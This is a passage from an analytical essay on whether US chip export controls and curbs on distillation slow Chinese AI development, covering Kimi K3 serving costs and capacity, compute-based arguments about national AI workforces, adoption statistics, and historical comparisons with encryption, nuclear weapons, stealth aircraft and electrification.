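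### Two routes narrow at once

In November 2026, Chinese developers ran into trouble with both rented chips and distillation. BIS (2026) announced the new rule on the 15th, describing it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. American AI companies had also become better at blocking distillation. Citing Reuters, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot began to distil Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out.

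*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives the most detailed account, based on people familiar with the companies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, planned to release its new flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but didn't. One source said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

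Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would mean no Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. If development speed depended only on computing power, a doubling of the gap would imply that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad.

On 23 November Z.ai released a different model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as those with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, about three to four times as many. If that is true, Z.ai has found a way to make up for some of the chips it lacks. But the gain in computing power would probably be smaller than the difference in size suggests, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. American companies could also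 adopt the design if they learned how it worked.

Early signs suggest that the rule is also affecting the rental market. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Prices also fall for other reasons, such as new data centres opening, so the drop is only weak evidence.

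### What caused the delays?

The new chip rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its original date. Z.ai had planned the release for November, the rule took effect on the 19th, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. Only one of the two people who described the delay connected it with distillation. If that person is right, the delay so far is better evidence that Z.ai depends on distillation than that it depends on rented chips, though companies also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons.

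Moonshot's 12-month figure is a forecast for a situation that hasn't happened yet. The rule allows small rentals, and BIS may grant some licences for large ones. Enforcement has also varied too much since 2022 to assume this rule will work as written. Chinese companies got around most earlier rules, or stockpiled what they needed before those rules took effect.

No one can observe how China's AI companies would have done without export controls. Europe is a poor comparison, since France, for example, differs from China in money, talent and the size of its home market. But it does show that access to chips isn't enough by itself. France's Mistral AI could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, yet by 2025 the best Chinese models were better than Mistral's.

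Because access to rented chips and to distillation narrowed at the same time, a general slowdown in Chinese AI wouldn't show which mattered more. The lag formula gives a rough estimate of each effect. If Chinese developers lost all the rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, they would have 36 per cent less computing power and their lag would grow by about two months. Losing the fourfold gain from distillation assumed in the earlier examples would add more than six months. Both estimates depend on guesses, and the new rule would hurt a company that rents most of its chips much more than the average developer.

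Comparing Chinese companies could be a better test than using the national average. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and has large data centres in China, while Moonshot seems to rely heavily on chips abroad. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 arrives very late in 2027 and Alibaba's next flagship doesn't, Moonshot's reliance on rented hardware is the likelier cause. If both are late, the loss of American models to learn from becomes a more plausible cause, although Alibaba has also rented chips in Southeast Asia.

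## Does having a model give the power to use it at scale?

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions two days later. The company said requests had far exceeded its forecasts and were close to the limit of its computing power, as reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). It reserved its chips for existing subscribers and said it would reopen sales gradually as it added capacity. Moonshot also gave the model away, publishing the weights by 27 July as it had promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

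For those ten days, Moonshot was the only company that had Kimi K3, and it couldn't run enough copies for everyone who wanted to pay. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the pause to China's shortage of AI chips. The shortage is probably part of the reason, though a sudden surge in demand can overwhelm any company. OpenAI had to limit image generation in March 2025 because its chips couldn't keep up with demand.

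### Fitting the model into memory

Chips can run a model quickly only if its weights fit into their own memory. Moonshot released most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each, so they should take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five of them would barely hold the weights.

The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes. The format adds an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, and the rest comes from the attention layers and other parts that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision. Six B300s can hold the files, but an operator also needs memory for users' conversations, and B300 servers normally come with eight chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running models, gives eight B300s as the minimum and warns that the model barely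 fits. Eight of the slightly older B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, provide only 1.54 terabytes, so an operator needs 16. Nvidia's deployment guide for the model uses 32 of the still older H200s to run one copy.

At the $40,000 per B300 that Epoch AI assumes, eight chips cost $320,000, not counting the rest of the server. The headline of 张 (2026), *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, gives a roughly similar minimum of 2 million yuan. Renting eight at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour per chip costs about $500,000 a year. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* estimates that a large cloud company that owns its chips pays much less, $2.26 an hour per chip. Any government can therefore afford to have Kimi K3, as can most universities and medium-sized companies.

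### From chips to users

Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor for Nvidia, measured how many people one eight-chip B300 server can handle. A single user got 101 tokens a second. With 64 requests running at once, the server produced 1,759 tokens a second in total, or about 27 for each request, which is still faster than most people read.

The server can have more than 64 users, because people pause to read and type. If it handles *C* requests at once, each answer takes *L* seconds and each user then pauses for *T* seconds, the number of active users it can support is

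N = C × (1 + T/L).

Openzeka's test answers were each 128 tokens long and took 4.66 seconds. At that rate, the server could support 682 users if each paused for 45 seconds between requests. But Kimi K3 usually reasons at length before it answers. If a typical answer took 2,000 tokens at the same speed, it would take 73 seconds, and the server could support about 104 users. An agent that never pauses constantly occupies one of the server's 64 places.

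The table applies these figures to the two governments imagined earlier, one with a hundred suitable chips and the other with a hundred thousand.

| Use of Kimi K3 | 100 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| People getting short answers | 8,200 | 8.5 million |
| People getting 2,000-token answers | 1,200 | 1.3 million |
| Agents working without a pause | 768 | 800,000 |

The bottom row is too optimistic, because Openzeka's prompts were as short as its answers. Lambda, an American cloud company, tested 16 B200s on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. They handled 32 requests at once, at 9 tokens a second each, which is two requests per chip instead of eight and a third of the speed. Real coding sessions are harder still. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* reports that a B300 system could run about nine of them at once at 57 tokens a second. The model needs at least eight B300s,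 so this is at most about one fast agent per chip, or 110,000 for the richer government. (SemiAnalysis also gives a rate of 6,083 tokens a second per chip. That includes all the old text an agent sends back with each request, so dividing it by one user's speed would give far too many users.)

Operators can't get around this limit just by making the model generate text faster. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. On Openzeka's server, this raised a single user's speed from 101 to 188 tokens a second. But with 64 users, it cut total speed from 1,759 tokens a second to 717, because the chips had no spare capacity for drafts that the large model would reject.

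Large installations also use their chips more efficiently. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked chips. Nvidia links its GB300s in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates that a million tokens cost 8 cents on GB300s and 11 cents on B300s when each user gets 57 tokens a second. So a thousand times as many chips may well do somewhat more than a thousand times the work.

### The argument from the number of copies

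Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, but thought this would matter less than most people expected. The commentary, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares AI systems to remote colleagues. A country can employ only as many of them as its computing power allows. Heim wrote that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute, and so could employ about ten times as many AI workers for drug discovery, logistics or AI research, even if each one were no better than its Chinese counterpart.

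Heim also used this argument to explain why export controls hadn't stopped China from producing good models. A country short of chips can still set aside enough to train one good model, but it runs short when it tries to serve customers at home and abroad or support several frontier companies at once. Moonshot's subscription pause fits this prediction well.

The figure of ten is a little high. Heim's own chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of the world's compute and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of about six and a half, and ChinaTalk's later count of Chinese chips implies a similar ratio. Also, not every extra copy is as useful as the first. If each doubling of the number of copies added only about 40 per cent to their combined value, six and a half times the compute would produce about two and a half times the value. That would still be a large advantage if both countries had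 equally good models.

### Agents and long reasoning

Since November 2025, agents have made it more important to be able to run many copies of a model. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that run models for customers. In April 2026, business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT.

Agents also need more memory than chatbots. In the coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, an agent's conversation grows with every step and can exceed 100,000 tokens. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens and the median reply about 150. To avoid processing the whole conversation again at each step, the server keeps its earlier calculations in memory, which leaves less room for other users. One person can also run several agents at once. In 44 per cent of the sessions described in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX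 v1.0 methodology*, the main agent started subagents to do part of the job.

Long reasoning has a similar effect. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, notes that if a model needs more compute per answer to perform well, the same chips can run fewer copies of it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 with maximum reasoning effort as the only setting, which probably made the company's shortage worse. It planned to add lower-effort settings later.

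An operator with spare chips can also get better results from the same weights by having an agent try a job many times and keeping an attempt that passes a test. Two countries with identical models can therefore differ in the quality of their results as well as the quantity, at least in fields where answers are easy to check.

Those successful attempts can then become training data for the next model. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim says this will blur the line between training and deployment, and cites AlphaGo, the Go program that learned partly by playing against itself. A country that can run more copies today therefore has a better chance of developing the next capability first.

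### The cost of a fixed capability

The main reply to Heim is that AI of any given quality quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of about 50-fold. Prices can fall because sellers accept lower profits, so the underlying cost may have fallen more slowly, but even a 9-fold fall in price each year is very fast.

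At such rates, a country with less compute can soon do any fixed amount of work. If the cost falls by a factor *f* each year and the leader has *R* times as much compute, the follower can run as many copies of a given quality as the leader does now after

t = ln R / ln f years.

If *R* is 6.5, the delay is about six months when costs fall 50-fold a year and ten months when they fall 9-fold. For a job of fixed size, such as translating a government's archives, the leader's advantage is mostly that it can do the job earlier.

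Most uses of AI have no fixed size, though. Elly Rostoum writes in an essay for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that demand for AI computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than efficiency has improved. Customers have responded to cheaper AI by using much more of it. The leader can still run more copies of a model than the follower at any given moment.

Part of the fall in cost comes from new chips, which China can't freely buy. SemiAnalysis found that running Kimi K3 at 164 tokens a second per user cost $4.85 per million tokens on H200s and $0.21 on GB300s, a 23-fold difference. The H200 is the better of the two Nvidia chips that Washington has recently let Chinese companies buy. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* cautions that nobody had yet written the software that older chips need to run this model well, so the hardware accounts for only part of the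 difference. Nvidia claims that its Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, cut the cost per token to as little as a tenth of what it was on the H200's generation, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*.

Anyone can adopt better methods. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek technique cuts the memory needed for a conversation by 93 per cent and spread throughout the Chinese industry within a year. The article draws on visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies by the analysts Azhar and Petrovic, who estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs between an eleventh and a twenty-eighth as much to run as a comparable Anthropic model.

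### When a smaller model will do

Many jobs don't need a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. A model with 7 billion weights needs about a fifteenth of the arithmetic per token and fits on a good laptop. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, estimates that small models could take over between 40 and 70 per cent of the calls that three open-source agents make to large ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on judgements about which calls seemed simple enough. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, argues that Chinese companies are aiming at this market with models that are cheap and good enough for mass use.

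China's use of AI looks surprisingly large for the number of chips it has. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the country has an eighth of America's deployable compute, yet processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western suppliers. That would mean over 16 times as many tokens per unit of compute.

Efficient engineering can hardly explain all of that. American companies spend much of their compute on training, and much of the Chinese total comes from popular services such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which probably run on fairly small models. The figures do show that a country short of chips can offer basic AI to a very large population. They don't show that China gets twice as much work out of AI, because a token from a small model costs little and may be worth little. The chip shortage will matter more if agents need frontier models to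 do work that people will pay for.

### Running on other companies' chips

A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to own all the chips that run its model. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of compute, but an open release lets them "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. Moonshot, one of these laboratories, can keep selling its own subscriptions while those companies serve customers it would have had to turn away.

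On the day Kimi K3 was released, five foreign hosting companies, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, were ready to run it, and Huawei had adapted it to its Ascend chips. An eight-chip server running the model nonstop for a year at Openzeka's rate would generate about 55 billion tokens. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million, those tokens would bring in about $830,000, while renting the chips would cost about $500,000. No server stays that busy, and competition pushes prices down, but a well-run host could still make money.

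Open release gives Moonshot reach but no control over the hosts that run its model. Each host decides whom to serve and can drop the model at any time, and the government where the servers are located can order it to. 张 concludes that the companies selling computing power gain most from the release. Those companies seem to agree, since Nvidia and Microsoft were among the first 25 signatories of a July 2026 open letter that asked Washington not to restrict open weights too early. Within days, the letter had 133 signatories.

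For China as a country, the benefit is mostly influence. If developers in Brazil or Indonesia build their products on Kimi K3, Chinese companies gain customers and a say in technical standards. But China can't rely on American-owned chips for its own most important work, especially in a crisis. Chan's argument answers Heim on how widely Chinese models can spread, but largely doesn't affect Heim's point about the size of China's own AI workforce.

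### Who actually uses AI?

A country may also have plenty of chips and do little with them. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on having the best models, and China as betting on rapid adoption across its economy and exports of "good enough" technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that America's advantage in compute will carry over to its models, but that China is most likely to lead in applications because it already builds factories and infrastructure faster. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that national power depends more on spreading a technology through the economy than on inventing it.

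Access to chips is a poor predictor of how many people use AI. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated what share of each country's working-age population had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 per cent, followed by Singapore with 61. The United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, was 24th with 28 per cent. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for market share, so they are least reliable where few people use Microsoft software.

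Estimates of AI use in China depend heavily on the method. China's official internet survey counted 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024 and 602 million a year later, or 43 per cent of the population. Microsoft's estimate is far lower, and the two can't both be right. But the official figures for both years come from the same source, and the number of users they report more than doubled while China was short of advanced chips.

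Income explains some of the difference between countries. Anthropic found in September 2025 that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person tended to use its model Claude about 0.7 per cent more per person, though its data leave out China, where it doesn't offer Claude. Language matters too. Microsoft's estimate for South Korea rose from 26 to 31 per cent during 2025, which Microsoft attributed partly to models becoming much better at Korean, along with government policy and popular new image features. Attitudes also vary. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

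The European Union offers a cleaner comparison, because companies in every member state can buy the same AI services over the internet. Eurostat found that 42 per cent of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but only 5 per cent of Romanian ones. Across the EU, 55 per cent of large companies used it and 17 per cent of small ones. Access to chips can't explain either gap. More likely causes are skills, digital records that software can work with, and managers who want to adopt AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that, among Danish workers in occupations that AI could affect, 83 per cent used chatbots when their employers encouraged it, compared with 47 per cent without that encouragement.

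Even wide use may not change an economy much at first. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys to Danish administrative records and found that chatbots had no effect on pay or working hours through 2024, ruling out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. The data predate agents that can do hours of work alone, so the effects in 2026 could be much larger. Still, the results suggest that the number of users is a bad measure of what a country gains from AI.

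A country's use of AI agents is limited by its chips or by how much suitable work its companies have for agents, whichever is scarcer. If it has enough chips for a million agents but its companies have suitable work for only 200,000, more chips won't raise their output, but better training or reorganised offices might. If its companies could use two million, it needs more chips. Moonshot had this kind of shortage in July, when its customers could have used more of Kimi K3 than it could supply. A country with spare chips can rent them out or use them for AI research, one of the jobs on Heim's list. The companies doing that research already know how to use agents, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy holds them back much less.

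## Did earlier technologies spread on their own?

Governments have tried to hold back useful technologies before, with very different results. In the 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe uses the term "military–economic adaptationism" for the idea that competition forces states to adopt whatever works. States and companies try many ways of producing goods and fighting wars, and competition weeds out the weaker ones. Eventually, most surviving states use similar technologies, whatever their people would have preferred.

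Dafoe thinks the argument from competition works best on a large scale. Personal choices, laws and tastes may explain most of what happens to a technology within one company over a few years, but competition makes them matter much less across dozens of states and a century.

The mechanism does not predict which states will modernise in time, as Japan and China show. In the nineteenth century, Western navies forced both countries to open their ports. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan then succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed, and point out that states differ in their ability to modernise. Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95 and took Taiwan. This fits Dafoe's account, but the account would also fit if China had modernised in time. Whether a state can catch up depends on what it needs in order to copy the technology.

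### Encryption

Encryption is close to pure information. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message with a secret number, the *key*, and anyone who has the procedure and an ordinary computer can use it. For decades after the Second World War, mostly armed forces and governments used encryption. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a key in private. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to discourage publication. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering institute that a talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

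Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the American government had more success restricting encryption products than papers. American law treated encryption as a munition, so each export needed a licence that named the customer, and approval could take months. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have built a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, but this was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the weaker product. Most companies sold the weak version to everyone, so the export controls also kept strong encryption from Americans.

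The strength of a good cipher depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quickly approve products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion different keys. A personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. With a 56-bit key, which required almost nothing extra from the user, the same computer would have needed 2¹⁶ months, or about 5,500 years.

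In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than US export rules allowed. Copies soon turned up abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year, but prosecutors dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government didn't try to stop it, probably because the US Constitution protects books. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code electronically and won in two courts, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

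Diffie and Landau give the internet and open-source software more credit for the relaxation of export rules than PGP, though PGP did embarrass the government. The internet gave banks, shops and ordinary people a reason to want strong encryption. Open-source software let foreign programmers add it to American operating systems themselves, so controlling a few large companies no longer helped much. European and Asian competitors were glad to serve customers who cared about security. By 1999 a bill to relax the rules had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The government gave in, and from January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products after a single review, whatever their key length.

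Information can sometimes be contained. By Diffie and Landau's reckoning, the controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. Although a determined person could still get strong encryption, the controls kept millions of people from using it for a long time, because most people use whatever comes with their computer.

Sastry and colleagues cite the government's failure to restrict the RSA algorithm as a reason to control chips instead of algorithms. A published AI method is about as hard to withdraw as PGP, the encryption program that used RSA. But a large AI model is harder to run, because PGP ran on computers that people already owned, while Kimi K3 needs at least eight B300 chips.

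### Nuclear weapons

Within days of the attack on Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of the physics behind the atomic bomb. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California tested how far a small country could get with such information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes this secret test, called the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory picked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them only unclassified material. In less than three years they produced a design for a plutonium bomb that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work.

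The three didn't have to make any plutonium. About five sixths of the money for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium can sustain an explosion, and it is very hard to separate from the rest because the two are chemically almost identical. International inspectors assume that a country needs about 25 kilograms of this uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, to make a first bomb.

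In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a bomb by 1964, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea got theirs later. South Africa built six and dismantled them.

This record is hard to reconcile with the strong form of technological determinism, the view that no effort could stop a technology from spreading. Nuclear weapons give a state an enormous military advantage, yet most states have gone without them for eighty years. Scarce material is only part of the reason. Germany, Japan and Sweden could have built a bomb, but Germany and Japan had American protection, and Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. A treaty and regular inspections made cheating riskier. Dafoe's mechanism should be weakest for a country whose ally competes on its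 behalf, and Germany's and Japan's alliances with the United States fit that prediction quite well.

Enriching uranium has also become easier. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity the early American plants needed, and they fit into much smaller buildings. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also bought a bomb design, but it lacked people who could turn the drawings and parts it had bought into working centrifuges. It gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched a useful amount of uranium.

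*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a bomb also takes this kind of practical skill. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected to have trouble making enough material but not turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

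The Soviet bomb program offers some support. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. Los Alamos had designed the original in only a little over two years. But Soviet engineers spent much of the four years waiting for plutonium, so the comparison doesn't show how much time they lost through lack of skill.

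If a technology depends this much on skill, people can lose the ability to make it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if all design work stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent them in part, even with the old documents. Something like this happened with a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that American weapons makers had last made in the 1980s. When they needed more around 2000, they had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than 90 million dollars.

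The United States did succeed, and engineers who know that something once worked are much better off than those who don't. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) therefore treats the loss of skill as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme for good, along with getting rid of its materials, its institutions and the value people attach to the weapons.

Uranium is the closest parallel to AI chips that either side has found, but the comparison fails where Toner said it does, because a bomb still takes kilograms of material. AI would also be harder to uninvent than the bomb. If everyone who worked on Kimi K3 retired tomorrow, perhaps nobody would know how to train a better version, but the existing one would still run.

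### Stealth aircraft and jet engines

A stealth aircraft's shape and coating send very little radar energy back to the radar. The principles have long been public. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published some of the key equations in 1962, and engineers at the American company Lockheed used them in the 1970s to design the first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117. The Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service.

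*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years because they have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows from about 45,000 with 300 components to about 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

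Complexity makes military technology harder to copy in two ways. First, an imitator now needs specialised laboratories, machines and suppliers to use a stolen design. In the First World War, a car factory could switch to making aircraft engines, but few civilian companies today work to the precision that a stealth fighter requires. On the F-117, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could spoil the stealth. Second, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, as it is in chip factories. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a fraction of that knowledge.

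Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy the best weapon of the day. In 1906 Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for only a little over a decade, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. Yet Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. German companies were making good turbines of their own by 1910–11, and Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as strong as 8 inches of the older British type. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

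China had far more help when it set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs. It also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia and hired engineers who had worked for Western companies. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior in stealth, engines and electronics, and by the prices they quote, it was only 16 to 30 per cent cheaper.

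Engines were the worst problem. The turbine blades in a modern fighter engine work in gas hotter than their melting point, and don't melt because air flowing through tiny channels inside them keeps them cool. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but in 2015 the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. At an air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s on display had Russian engines. At one point, the engines in China's copy of an older Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the original.

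Other parts of the case are weaker. Gilli and Gilli had little information about the J-20's radar and software, and largely inferred from problems elsewhere that both were poor. The comparison with Germany also doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that of wealth. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the late 1990s was still poor, though growing fast. Their best answer to this objection is Japan, which was rich and technically advanced when it developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16 with American help. The F-2 was no better than the newer F-16s and cost at least twice as much.

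The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments use export controls and patents because technical difficulty isn't enough to stop imitation. It suggests that China may have struggled partly because American law kept it from buying the machines and parts it needed. The article adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which countries also obtain advanced technology legally. Gilli and Gilli also dispute Michael Horowitz's earlier warning that military technology could become "lootable". He replied with Shahryar Pasandideh in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), an exchange in the journal *International Security*. Gilli and Gilli defended their position in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), where they stress that a fighter allows very little error and that even a 0.1 per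 cent chance of engine failure is too high for an aircraft with a single engine.

A Soviet case suggests that both sides are partly right. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to make them. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union better machines, with controllers from a Norwegian company, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. The export controls had mattered because the Soviet Union still lacked the machines after it had the information.

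Since 2019, China has begun putting its own engines in the J-20 and has shown a second stealth fighter, the J-35. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities*, an opinion piece, claims that China has caught up with the West or even overtaken it. That claim goes well beyond the article's evidence, which includes Pakistani reports of shooting down Indian aircraft. Gilli and Gilli argued that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it would fail, and the twelve years and 22 billion dollars it has spent support their argument.

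They expected AI to make imitation even harder, because autonomous weapons need more software. The comparison with jet engines works well for chipmaking equipment, including the former employees and second-hand parts, but badly for AI models. Fifty terabytes of stolen data didn't give China a working F-22, whereas the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 are the complete model, and every copy performs as well as the original. Chinese developers have also trailed the American frontier by months, not twelve years.

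### Electricity and machine tools

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about how technology spreads within a country. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a *general-purpose technology* through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Many scholars have instead thought that a country rises by dominating a new *leading sector*, such as chemicals or electronics, while that sector is growing fast.

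The contest between Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century is one of Ding's main cases. Germany had the star chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into precise parts. American factories used them to make interchangeable parts. The methods spread from one industry to the next, and car makers relied on skills developed in making sewing machines and bicycles. The machines weren't secret, and Germany could buy or copy them. Ding argues that the United States had the advantage because it had many ordinary engineers who knew how to use them.

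Electricity shows why this takes so long. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories. A typical factory had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch off those they weren't using. This usually required a new building and engineers who knew how to plan it. It took until around 1920 for motors to drive about half the machinery.

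In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the reviewers find Ding's argument persuasive about the past but raise several problems. Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology early enough for the theory to be useful. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want the theory to specify in advance which kinds of training work. Otherwise, a country's training system counts as good because the technology spread, and the theory can't be disproved. Ding concedes that the book doesn't specify this, and replies that the form of training has changed over time, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees.

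Another of Ding's cases is Japan's failure to overtake the United States after the 1980s. Ding says that Japan led in consumer electronics but that computers spread more widely through the American economy. David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had far too few people. Ding replies that Japan reached about 85 per cent of American output per person and 71 per cent of total output. These figures must use different measures. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 per cent of American output per person, its total output would be only about 43 per cent of America's. Kang's objection therefore has some force, though it can't explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up.

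Ding's theory suggests that the United States has the advantage in AI for now, because it has more people who can put AI to use across the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, quotes Ding's view that the outcome will depend on how well each country spreads AI "over many decades". Ding also criticises American policymakers for worrying so much about leaks to China, and thinks turning away Chinese students would do more harm to the United States.

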